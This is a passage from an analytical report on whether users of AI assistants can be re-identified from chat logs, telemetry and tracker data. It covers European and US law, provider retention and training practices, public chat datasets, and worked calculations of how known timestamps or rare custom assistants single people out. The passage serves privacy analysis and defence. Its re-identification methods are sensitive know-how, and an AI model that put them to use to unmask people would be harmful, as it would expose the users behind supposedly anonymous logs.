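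A dataset that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but the holder must investigate further. A log with a unique trace fails No Record Isolation, so the holder must ask whether anyone could use the trace to single out a person. This criterion applies to the released data, so a table that is *k*-anonymous across all its fields would meet it, despite Cohen and Nissim's objection.

Two of the draft's examples closely match the conditions for naming someone. In one, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knew these details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could learn the diagnosis. The institute concludes that the patients are protected against this kind of linkage because nobody likely to obtain the table would know who is in it.

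In the other example, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right. The EDPB does not count this as identification, because they cannot tell which salary is correct.

The draft is otherwise strict, treating people as identified once they are distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one example, an advertising company uses a pseudonym to recognise devices across several websites and decide which advertisements to show. The EDPB considers the users identified even though the company never learns their names.

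The EDPB also warns data holders against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people. It lists partners, friends and colleagues among those who might have the necessary outside knowledge. If the chance of identification is more than insignificant for anyone in a dataset, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the holder treats the identifiable records separately. The invented release with the data broker would therefore not be anonymous, because 86 people can expect to be named even though the average success rate is 0.9%.

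The European Commission has proposed changing the legal definition of personal data to match the court's ruling, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS expressed "marked unease" about the proposed change, according to the National Law Review.

### The approach in the United States

US law relies more on separate rules for each kind of data. HIPAA covers health records, and other federal laws cover education records and the census. Health records can be de-identified under HIPAA either by removing the fields listed in its Safe Harbor rule or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The expert can consider what a likely recipient knows, much as under the European test.

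California's consumer privacy law applies to a wider range of companies. It treats data as de-identified if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the data de-identified, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract. The EDPB accepts such contracts only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore a contract.

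### Whether unicity alone makes data personal

People who think high unicity should be enough can point to the Working Party's use of the phone study. They can also argue that a company does not need someone's name to treat that person differently. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* makes a related argument. A United Nations data centre accepts a re-identification risk of up to 5%, while the paper's lowest estimate of unicity for 60 million people is 22%. But unicity is not the same as re-identification risk, as the invented broker's low success rate shows.

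The argument from time is more persuasive, because a data holder can measure unicity before a release but cannot know what outsiders will learn afterwards or take back a file that others have copied. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that the harm can last, since once someone has linked a subscriber to a Netflix record, any new pseudonym she uses to discuss the same films could lead back to her.

The opposing argument starts from the wording of Recital 26, which mentions singling out as one means of identifying a person and makes identifiability depend on whether anybody is reasonably likely to use it. *EDPS v SRB* requires examining what a particular recipient could do, and the EDPB's draft states that failing one criterion does not settle the question. Cohen and Nissim also accept that isolation alone proves little, since a blind guess can achieve it 37% of the time.

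This second reading fits current European law better, but it does little to help a company that runs an assistant. As long as the company keeps the key linking logs to users' accounts, the logs are personal data for the company, whatever their unicity. If it gives a feature-level log to a few researchers under strict controls, it may be able to show that none of them could identify anyone. That is much harder with a published log, because a user's colleagues can download it too. If the log includes conversation text, even a stranger may find enough in a single trace to work out whose it is, as the reporters did with Thelma Arnold's searches.

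## How chat and telemetry logs are stored, shared and published

The company that runs an AI assistant holds the most complete log of what its users do. Contractors, lawyers and researchers receive partial copies, usually without account names. What an attacker could do with a copy depends mostly on whether it still contains the conversation text and a persistent user ID.

### What the provider records

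According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company records the IP address, browser settings and time of each request to ChatGPT and its other services. It also records the features people use, the actions they take, when they rate a reply, and their time zone, country and type of device. The device details include the device's name, which on a phone is often the owner's first name. The violin teacher's invented record had seven fields besides the text, and a real one would have considerably more. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised in September, describes log and usage data in the same words.

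OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons. In May 2025, for example, a US court ordered it to preserve even deleted chats as possible evidence in a copyright case. That obligation lasted until September 2025.

Another exception covers chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the user's account to improve its models. If the violin teacher deletes her letter after that, OpenAI can keep its copy. The copy is no longer linked to her account, but the text may still mention her pupils and the new studio.

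In its policy, OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data unless legally obliged to, much as California's privacy law requires. It also reserves the right to share this data with third parties. The promise restricts OpenAI, but a recipient's chances of identifying someone depend on what OpenAI removed from the data, and the policy sets no technical standard for what must be removed.

### Training on chats

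OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can switch off "Improve the model for everyone", but if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Codex, its coding assistant, has a separate setting for the files and other context around a task. OpenAI may also train on sessions in a special-access programme for security work, whatever the user has chosen. Training is off by default for business plans and for developers who connect their own software.

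OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out of training applies only to new conversations. It also says the company takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data, which is a weaker commitment than removing all of it.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely.

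Companies differ in how much a user's choices affect how long chats are kept. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days if the user refuses. Google stated in its Gemini help pages in 2025 that it could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. The three-year and five-year limits are much longer than the few months over which the phone studies matched people's behaviour.

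### The contractors' copy

OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. They do not see usernames, but Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that they can read whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove such information first, but acknowledged that some gets through.

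Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes that ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats to personalise its replies. Constantin reports that the summary sometimes shows what the person has previously used the chatbot for and where they may live. This removes some of the protection, because a contractor who rates the violin teacher's letter would otherwise see only that chat. A summary that mentions Uruguay, Icelandic and a music school would add the most revealing parts of her trace, even without a persistent user ID to link her chats.

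OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI warns on the model's page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Even a perfect filter for names and addresses would probably leave "violin pupils" in place, because the phrase is only a quasi-identifier.

Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the story ran and later pointed to a help page. By December 2026, OpenAI stated on a help page that authorised staff and service providers may access chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. An earlier page, OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, already mentioned sending portions of chats to service providers for "data annotation". OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but few users would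 understand from that phrase that a stranger might read their chats.

Anthropic also has humans review chats from people who have switched on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google displays a notice in Gemini that humans review some saved chats.

### Research inside the companies

A company can study its users without letting its researchers read their messages. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to remove personal information from a sample of messages. Other models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers worked with the labels. To relate ChatGPT use to people's occupations, they used a data clean room, a restricted system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. They checked the automatic labels against human judgements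 on conversations from WildChat, a public dataset.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Microsoft researchers Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users over time, analysing 812,650 conversations, an average of 68 per user. They deliberately included many heavy users, so the average is not typical. Microsoft linked each person's chats through account logins and cookies, then replaced the identities with codes. Software removed details such as email addresses and financial information, and the researchers reported only figures that covered more than 200 users.

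The researchers also drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations per day, regardless of who had written them. Microsoft has published neither sample, but if both leaked, an attacker would find long traces in the users' file and mostly isolated chats in the daily sample. The same software had scrubbed the text of both, so the difference comes from how the researchers drew the samples.

### Anthropic's interview transcripts

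Anthropic releases most of its research on Claude's users as aggregate statistics, but on 4 December 2025 it published the full transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The transcripts resemble chats with an assistant, but they are not usage logs, because the participants knew they were taking part in a study.

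Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, quotes the interviewer telling people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", and argues that participants could reasonably have expected anonymity. The scientists' interviews began with a request to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and such a description can be enough to identify the scientist.

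Li linked some interviews to published research and contacted Anthropic a day after the release, suggesting that it withdraw the dataset and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its own redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

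The consent form is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it described the release. But Anthropic's promise not to attribute someone's words doesn't prevent a reader from working out who was speaking. Advice to omit identifying details is also hard to follow when the interviewer keeps asking for more about the project.

### Twenty million chats for the lawyers

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT logs to outsiders came out of copyright lawsuits by news organisations and other plaintiffs. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer chats. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) quotes her reasons and OpenAI's objections at length.

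OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant chats. It said the news organisations had conceded that at least 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, leaving at most 2,000 useful chats. Wang replied that users were protected by OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the chats and by a court order restricting what the lawyers could do with them. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

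OpenAI was ordered to de-identify the logs and to produce them "in whole", which in the passage Techdirt quotes appears to mean the whole sample rather than a selection of relevant chats. Techdirt sees a contradiction between the two requirements, but its other objections are stronger. It estimates that at least 100 lawyers might have access to the logs, and the text itself can reveal who wrote it.

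It is hard to remove all personal details from so much text. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, many of which had become public through the chatbot's "share" feature, and found more than 550 different email addresses. At the same rate, 20 million chats would contain roughly 234,000, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave about 2,300. The court's sample may contain more or fewer, because people who share their chats are not typical users.

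Linking one person's chats to one another would be harder. If OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from 20 billion stored chats, each chat would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. A user with 100 chats would then have about a 10% chance of appearing at all and a 0.5% chance of appearing more than once. Even with a persistent user ID on every chat, most people in such a sample would have only one chat in it. The remaining risk would come mainly from the content of each chat.

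### Chats that anyone can download

WildChat, the best-known public collection, contains chats from people who knew that researchers would publish them. The Allen Institute for AI collected the chats by offering free chatbots based on OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Visitors needed no account but had to consent twice to the collection and release of their conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

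The original WildChat release had a million conversations. The larger version extends to July 2025. According to its documentation, *WildChat-4.8M* (2025), the 4.8 million in its name is the total before chats by minors and toxic chats were removed. Anyone can download 3,199,860 conversations, but a version that includes the toxic ones requires approval.

The researchers removed personal data with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting names, addresses and similar details, along with their own rules and manual corrections. They used TruffleHog to find passwords and access keys. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that sensitive information remained in earlier releases despite such filtering. People can ask for their chats to be removed, but they must first find them in the data and supply the code of each conversation or message. Removal also does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

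LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, came from a website where visitors tried out and compared chatbots. Visitors agreed to the use of their conversations through the site's terms. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove personal information and published the text without user IDs, times or locations.

ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations that people had made public by creating a share link, though they did not agree to the inclusion of their chats in a research dataset. In September 2026, an extension, *sharetrawl* (2026), contained 244,484 conversations from nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its maintainers search web archives, social media and forums for new links every week.

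The dataset's maintainers approve each access request by hand and forbid attempts to identify people. But the dataset includes the original link to almost every conversation, and often the place where the maintainers found it. This may be a public post by the chat's author, under a username or real name. An attacker could then identify the author without comparing any behaviour, although the person who posted a link to a conversation is not always its author.

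SWE-Chat contains about 6,000 conversations between software developers and coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its creators filtered out the personal information they detected, but each conversation still includes a GitHub username or project name. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) had to remove usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses from the developers' messages before using the data to test anonymity.

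| Dataset | Consent | Personal-data filter | Persistent user ID | Timestamps | Location or headers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Asked twice before chatting | Presidio, own rules, TruffleHog | Hashed IP address | To the second | Country, state, browser and language headers | Both sides |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website's terms of use | Personal information removed where found | None | None | None | Both sides |
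| ShareChat | User created a public link | De-identified before release | None | On some chats | None | Both sides |
| *sharetrawl* | User created a public link | None for ordinary personal details | None, but includes the share link | On most chats | None | Both sides |
| SWE-Chat | Developer's project was public | Detected personal information removed | GitHub username or project name | Yes | Whatever the GitHub profile shows | Both sides |
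| Anthropic's interviews | Agreed to release of transcripts | Some details redacted | None | None | None | Both sides |

### Grouping WildChat conversations by user

The same IP address always gives the same hash. If the hash is computed with a secret value, outsiders cannot recover the address, but they can still see which conversations came from the same address. WildChat's documentation suggests linking conversations from the same user by combining the hash with the request headers, which describe the browser, operating system and preferred languages.

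*WildVis* (2024) describes a public website where visitors can click on a hashed address to see only the conversations linked to it, with no programming needed. The paper presents the study of individual users' conversation patterns as one use of the site.

The groups are approximate. A family or office may share an address, which merges several people's chats, while someone who switches from home wi-fi to a mobile network gets a new address and a second trace. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to exclude shared networks by dropping addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and about 677,000 conversations, more than a fifth of the dataset. The remaining 2,522,330 conversations came from 1,830,631 addresses, an average of 1.4 each.

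Some of those addresses appear to belong to programs rather than people chatting. In the later part of the data, Hicke and Tomlinson found many nearly identical prompts, for tasks such as translation, that looked automated. Pham and colleagues also found many automated messages. They kept chats with three recent models, removed duplicates and grouped the rest by hashed address, browser header and language header. This left 25,357 apparent users with an average of seven conversations each.

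Adding the headers separates two relatives with different phones, but it also splits one person's trace whenever a browser update changes the headers. Pham and colleagues accepted this because split traces can only make their attack look weaker.

The times are unusually precise. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) explains that WildChat records to the second when OpenAI created each reply and when the chatbot's server received it. A colleague would rarely know the time so exactly, but an employer's network log might record it. The employer could then link a hashed address to a particular employee who had used the chatbot at work.

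### Logs without the conversation

Telemetry is the automatic record of how people use software. It can contain a good deal about a user even when it leaves out their conversations. OpenAI's categories of log, usage and device data would be enough to trace in detail which features a person uses.

Coding assistants can record more individual actions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an employer can collect telemetry about its developers, including when a session starts, how many lines of code change, how much text the model processes, which tools it runs and whether the developer accepts or rejects an edit. The records can contain an account ID and email address, but they leave out the text of prompts unless the employer chooses to collect it. A day's work can therefore produce hundreds of timed events without any conversation text.

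Some public logs of this general kind offer no way to follow a person from one request to the next. Microsoft has released records of requests to language models on Azure, its cloud service, so that engineers can study server load. The records give the time of each request and the length of the prompt and reply, but no user ID.

None of the large assistant providers appears to have published feature-level traces of individual users. A researcher can make a rough substitute by deleting the text from WildChat and keeping the hashed IP address, times, model, language and headers. But WildChat's users had only a simple chat window, so the substitute would not record file uploads, web searches or other features of current assistants. SWE-Chat does record tool use, but Pham and colleagues could use data from only 146 of its developers.

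## Singling out a user from assistant usage features, and the comparison with app lists

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of unicity in an AI assistant's telemetry. Outside researchers lack the feature-level traces they would need for one, but simple arithmetic and measurements of similar data give a partial answer.

The closest measurements come from educational software. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, ran the unicity procedure on four sets of learning logs. Two came from an e-book reader that 51 university students and 752 secondary school students used for a semester. The others came from 115,222 users of the language app Duolingo and 297,915 users of an English test app. The e-book logs record the time of each operation, such as turning a page or adding a highlight, so they look much like an assistant's feature-level trace. The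 paper assumes that the attacker knows the times of a few random events only to the minute, because an outsider would rarely know the second.

Ito and colleagues report a substantial risk of re-identification, but their result does not transfer directly to assistants. Pupils in one class are harder to tell apart because they turn pages in the same minute, but easier because a school has far fewer people than an assistant has users.

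The three calculations below cover common functions, rare add-ons and times of use. They use invented round numbers except where a source is named, and treat a person's habits as unrelated to one another unless otherwise stated.

### Common functions

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and an attacker knows that the target uploads files, generates images, talks to the assistant by voice and schedules tasks. If 10% of users do each of these things, and the four habits are independent, then 0.1^4 of users, or one in 10,000, do all four, which leaves the attacker with 10,000 candidates.

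Each further function of this kind divides the candidates by ten. With eight known functions, the attacker should expect one other person to match, and the target is unique only 37% of the time. With nine, the figure is 90%. But few users have nine such habits. If the assistant offers 30 functions and 10% of people use each, the average user has three. The share of people with exactly the same three, and none of the other 27, is

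0.1^3 × 0.9^27 ≈ 0.0058%,

or about 5,800 people. A typical user would stay hidden even from someone who knew every function she used and every one she did not, whereas a complete app list is unique for about 99% of people.

Real habits are correlated, which usually makes people harder to single out. Suppose that only a fifth of users ever go beyond plain chat, and that within this group, half use any given one of the four functions, independently of the others. Each function is still used by 10% of all users, but the share who use all four is now 0.2 × 0.5^4 = 1.25%. The attacker has 1.25 million candidates instead of 10,000.

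The size of the candidate pool matters just as much. In a log of one company's 500 employees, an average of 0.05 other people would match the target on four unrelated functions, so the target would be unique 95% of the time. If the functions were related as above, about six colleagues would match.

### Custom assistants and connectors

Some chatbots let people add custom assistants and connectors that only a few others use. A custom assistant is a version of the chatbot with its own instructions, such as how to mark essays. A connector links the chatbot to another service, such as a calendar or a company database.

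There are many custom assistants because anyone can make one by writing a set of instructions. OpenAI's GPT Store alone has more than 3 million, according to *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). That is well over twice the number of apps in the Sony phone data.

These items should behave much like rare apps. If a custom assistant has 1,000 users among 100 million people, knowing that the target uses it leaves 1,000 candidates. If the target also uses a second, unrelated assistant with 1,000 users, an average of 0.01 other people use both, so the target is unique 99% of the time.

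A person's interests are usually related, however. The violin teacher might use one custom assistant for Icelandic spelling and another for planning string lessons. If 1% of the people who used the first also used the second, ten people would have used both. The attacker would then need one more fact, such as her country.

A connector can be even more revealing. If a company built one for its own database, a trace that includes it almost certainly belongs to one of the company's staff. If there are 300 staff, an average of 0.3 others would match the target on three common functions, and the target would be unique 74% of the time. Among all users, the same three functions would leave 100,000 candidates.

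The size of the catalogue does not show how many people use custom assistants or connectors. Most phones have at least a few rare apps, but an assistant user may have neither of these features. If only 5% of users had either, a random sample of users would show low unicity on features, even though those 5% would be about as easy to single out as phone owners whose rarest apps are known.

### Times of use

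Every user has times, including someone who only types questions. Suppose a million users have seven conversations each, the average that Pham and colleagues found in WildChat, and that these fall evenly over the 525,600 minutes of a year. Then

7,000,000 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 13

conversations start in any given minute. An attacker who knows one minute at which the target started a conversation has about 13 other people to consider.

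A second known minute changes this completely. The chance that another given user started conversations in both minutes is about 7 × 6 ÷ 525,600², or one in 6.6 billion. Among a million users, the expected number of others who match is 0.00015, so the two minutes single out the target more than 99.9% of the time. The same calculation for less precise times gives these expected numbers of other matching users:

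| Precision of each known time | One known time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 13 | 0.00015 | Practically none |
| Hour | 800 | 0.55 | 0.0003 |
| Day | 19,000 | 315 | 4 |

Two known hours single out the target 58% of the time, and three almost always do. With 100 million users, every figure in the table is 100 times larger, but two known minutes still match only 0.015 other people on average.

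People do not chat evenly around the clock. If all the conversations took place in 2,000 working hours, knowing the minute of two of a person's conversations would still be enough to single out nearly everyone. Knowing only the hour of two conversations would leave an average of about ten other people who match, and knowing the hour of three would leave 0.03.

Seven conversations is also a short trace. The 1,057 ChatGPT histories donated for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) contain about 1,170 messages each. If each of a million users sent that many messages in a year, one known minute would match about 2,200 other people, two would match five, and three would match 0.01. An attacker therefore needs to know about one more minute to single someone out in a busier log, but there are also many more minutes to learn. The known minutes would have to come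 from different conversations, since someone who sends a message at 10:14 is quite likely to send another at 10:15.

### Logs without a user ID

An attacker who knows two minutes when a user was using the assistant can single them out only if the log has a persistent user ID. Without one, the attacker finds about 14 conversations in the first minute and 14 in the second, including the target's. The times don't show which conversations in the two groups came from the same user.

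Other fields can sometimes link a user's records even without an ID. Almost every Icelandic conversation from Uruguay probably comes from the same few people, so removing the violin teacher's ID would only partly break up her trace. Removing the ID would protect a Spanish speaker in Uruguay much better.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competitors, and the European Commission has set out how to anonymise it. Two recent studies of Google search records disagree about how easily one person's records can be linked. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) reports that more than 24% of search records over six months had a unique combination of query text, location, device type and inferred language, and that metadata can link several records of one person "with very high probability". In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026),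 however, identifying the person behind a record did not usually lead to a wider search history.

These results are compatible if metadata can link some people's searches but not most people's. For assistant logs, they suggest that removing the user ID greatly limits what an attacker learns but doesn't make linkage impossible. The 24% figure is too high an estimate for feature-level traces because it depends on the wording of each query.

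### Employers, networks and people nearby

An employer is well placed to know when its staff used an assistant. It can collect telemetry from a tool such as Claude Code, and it may have office network records, which can show when each computer connected to the assistant's website even if staff use private accounts. It could collect dozens of these times for each employee, with a precision of minutes or better. Two or three would usually be enough to find that employee in a published log that had persistent IDs and equally precise times.

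Internet providers and operators of public wi-fi can also see connection times. Encryption hides the content but not the size and timing of the data packets. Researchers have long used such patterns to guess which website a person is visiting, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. An agent that calls several tools in turn may leave a more distinctive pattern than a single question, so an observer might learn something about which features a person uses, as well as when they use the assistant.

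People who see the user's screen know less about times but more about features. A colleague may notice which model is running, which connectors are switched on and the titles of earlier chats, but will probably remember only that it was Tuesday afternoon. In the table above, three such memories would single out the user if each were accurate to the hour, but if each were accurate only to the day, about four other people would also match. A screenshot in a group chat can be more useful, because it may show the phone's clock next to the assistant.

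### Trackers on the assistant's own page

Many assistants' websites contain trackers, which are code that reports visitors' actions to advertising or analytics companies. The reports usually arrive within moments, so these companies can learn precisely when someone used the assistant.

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 manuscript from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. All nine used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the team counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed links to conversations, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a persistent identifier.

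The tests took place in Spain in May 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The researchers asked health questions while varying the cookie settings, the type of account and whether they shared the chat. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, breaks down the results for the websites:

| Item | Which websites sent it | Who received it |
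|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five of the nine | Nine trackers |
| Title of the conversation | Three of the nine | Nine companies, including Meta and TikTok |
| Prompt text and screenshot | Grok, when a user shared a chat | Meta and TikTok |
| Conversation ID | ChatGPT and Claude | Datadog, a software monitoring company |

Actual prompts and screenshots were therefore disclosed much less often than links. A link can still be enough to read a chat if the page is public, as Grok's conversation pages were by default.

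The identifiers included cookies, Android's advertising ID and hashed email addresses. Hashing an address gives little protection here, because any company that already knows the address can compute the same hash and compare the two.

Refusing cookies helped only partly. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active afterwards. According to Cornelißen, refusing cookies on Claude stopped the site from forwarding events to eleven advertising platforms, but trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference, and the study did not cover business plans.

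*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a larger American study, examined whether the same company receives both the conversation and the user's identity. It tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 by creating accounts and asking about topics such as the weather, a dentist or symptoms of anxiety. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the exact prompt.

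Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 disclosed titles or prompts, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in hashed form. In eight cases, a single company received both the address and the conversation data. Bekos and colleagues saw how the company could connect them in six of those cases, because both were in the same request or the requests carried the same identifier. A long-lived cookie can also link one conversation to the next, which gives the tracking company its own persistent user ID regardless of what the chatbot provider does with its logs.

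ChatGPT was among the exceptions. It sent the email address to Google and the title to Meta, so neither company received both. By the time of the team's follow-up experiment, ChatGPT and Grok had removed those trackers, so findings about particular services can go out of date within weeks.

Some trackers receive feature-level data along with details that identify the user. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of 20 chatbots while asking each for "pregnancy test near me". Character.AI sent the analytics service Statsig a record of which experimental features the user was seeing, along with their email address, internal ID and IP address. On the Claude and Mistral sites, a customer support tool sent the user's name and email address to the company Intercom whenever the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the tool.

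Fifteen of the 20 chatbots sent conversation links or IDs to outside companies. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, in which Jazlan and colleagues saw no names, email addresses or conversation data reach a third party.

Browser add-ons are another source. UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* examines nine AI browser assistants, which often passed personal information to third-party trackers.

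These researchers could see what left the user's device but not what the recipients did with it, and they do not report that any company matched it to a released log. However, a company with an email address and the exact times of two conversations has what the calculation above requires. If the log kept its original conversation IDs, the company would not need the times, because it could find the user's trace with one ID it had already received.

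### Where app lists and assistant logs differ

The comparison with app lists depends on seven properties.

| Property | App list | Assistant log | Risk compared with an app list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Up to about a million apps | Dozens of built-in functions, millions of custom assistants | Lower for most users |
| Rarity | A few rare apps on most lists | Rare items for some users only | Lower for most users |
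| Stability | Changes slowly | Functions change often, past times never | Lower across periods, no lower within one |
| Form | A set of names | A sequence of timed events | Higher |
| Who can read it | Other apps, data buyers | The provider, with partial views for others | Lower |
| Records per user | One | Many, joined by an ID | Higher with the ID, much lower without |
| Shared vocabulary | The same app names everywhere | Functions differ by provider, times do not | Lower for functions, higher for times |

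A built-in assistant function reaches all users at once, so it rarely distinguishes anyone. People add apps to their phones one by one, however, and small differences in their choices build up over years. Someone who collects custom assistants in the same way is easier to single out than ordinary users.

Assistant usage traces are unusual in that the provider causes many of the changes in them. When a company replaces its default model, millions of traces change on the same day. An attacker who knows which model someone used last year may find that everyone has since switched. But if the log covers last year, that information is still correct, and knowing a time when the person used the assistant during that period is as useful as ever.

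To match a user's activity across different periods, an attacker has to rely on habits. *Beyond Screen Time* tested this with 4.6 million app-opening events from 1,972 people in three groups. Given an unlabelled trace of someone's activity, the method identified the right person on its first guess 15–22% of the time. A random guess in the smallest group, with 243 people, would have been right 0.4% of the time. The logs covered only apps that participants had chosen to monitor, so accuracy might be higher with a fuller record. It would probably be lower for an assistant that someone opens twice a week.

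Whether data are stored as a set or a sequence is partly a choice. Achara and colleagues, for example, built each app list by merging seven months of records. A provider could merge the records in a usage log the same way, which would remove the times and, with them, most of the information that singles out an ordinary user.

Few outsiders can obtain a complete assistant trace, whereas complete app lists have been for sale. Sekara and colleagues cite TalkingData, a Chinese company that collected and sold data on the app use of more than 750 million people. Trackers usually capture only part of what happens in a chat. This gap in access is narrowing, though. Bekos and colleagues mention a report of malicious browser extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms.

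The number of records per user may matter most to anyone who wants to protect a log. An app list stays intact when its user ID is deleted, because all the apps are in one record, but deleting the ID from an assistant log breaks each trace into separate events, which are far less distinctive. Training may also remove these IDs, although users' own words can still link the events.

Two datasets can be compared only if they share a vocabulary. App lists can be compared because an app has the same name in every list. Achara and colleagues point out that hashing the names would not prevent this, since an attacker can hash the names of known apps too. Assistant functions are harder to compare, because one provider's "projects" may have no exact equivalent elsewhere and a custom assistant usually exists on only one service. Times need at most a time zone conversion, so an office network log and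 a chat log can be compared directly.

### Why the analogy may still hold

Four of the seven properties make the assistant user harder to single out, but counting them is misleading because one very precise kind of fact can outweigh several vague ones. In the Shanghai phone data, a few records of app use singled out nearly everyone once the times were precise enough. An assistant log with precise times and persistent IDs has the same structure. The small number of built-in functions gives little protection if an attacker can single out users without knowing which functions they used.

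The advertising company in the 2015 app study could see some of a person's apps through its advertising library. Similarly, a company with a tracker on an assistant's page gets part of a person's trace, which it could use to find the rest in another dataset. In some respects it has an advantage over the advertising company, because it may have the person's email address and the exact times of use. The largest companies also receive data from several assistants; in the tests by Bekos and colleagues, Google and Meta each received titles or prompts from eight general-purpose chatbots.

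The company still lacks the second dataset. Twitter had a complete app list for each user and could have shared it. The large assistant providers have not published traces with persistent IDs. WildChat has both the IDs and times to the second, but its users visited a free research site, so commercial trackers on ChatGPT or Claude would have recorded different conversations. For now, the attack is most plausible when a provider gives a pseudonymised log to a company that already runs trackers on the provider's site, or when such a log leaks.

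The analogy is weaker if a log contains only a list of functions for each user. How much weaker depends on how many people have rare custom assistants or connectors, and on how many users each of these items has. A provider could measure this without releasing any traces by drawing users at random, taking a few items from each user's list, and publishing only the share of users that those items single out. The provider would need to report separate figures for random items and for each person's rarest items, because random and rare apps gave very different results in the Sony phone data.

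## Re-identification from the text of conversations

The text of a chat can reveal far more about its author than a record of which functions she used. From the violin teacher's request for help with her letter, an attacker can learn a topic (violin lessons), a style (her spelling and how she phrases requests) and some facts (she has pupils and a new studio). The attacker can compare these with almost anything written by or about her elsewhere. Unlike feature-level traces, which are comparable only if they record the same functions or times, texts can be compared without shared fields. An attacker can use a language model to detect that "my violin pupils" and "string teacher, Montevideo" may describe the same person.

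Ko and colleagues point out that chats also draw out more detail than searches, because the assistant asks questions. A search for "wrist pain" reveals little, but an assistant might ask when the pain began, and the teacher might answer that it started after a concert in March. Her combined answers may fit only her, even if each one fits many people.

Researchers have tested whether a provider can link anonymous chats to an account it already knows, whether a model can infer traits such as age and country, and whether a model with web search can name the author. These are separate problems because inferring that a user is a Brazilian woman, for example, does not identify her.

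### Linking anonymous chats to a known account

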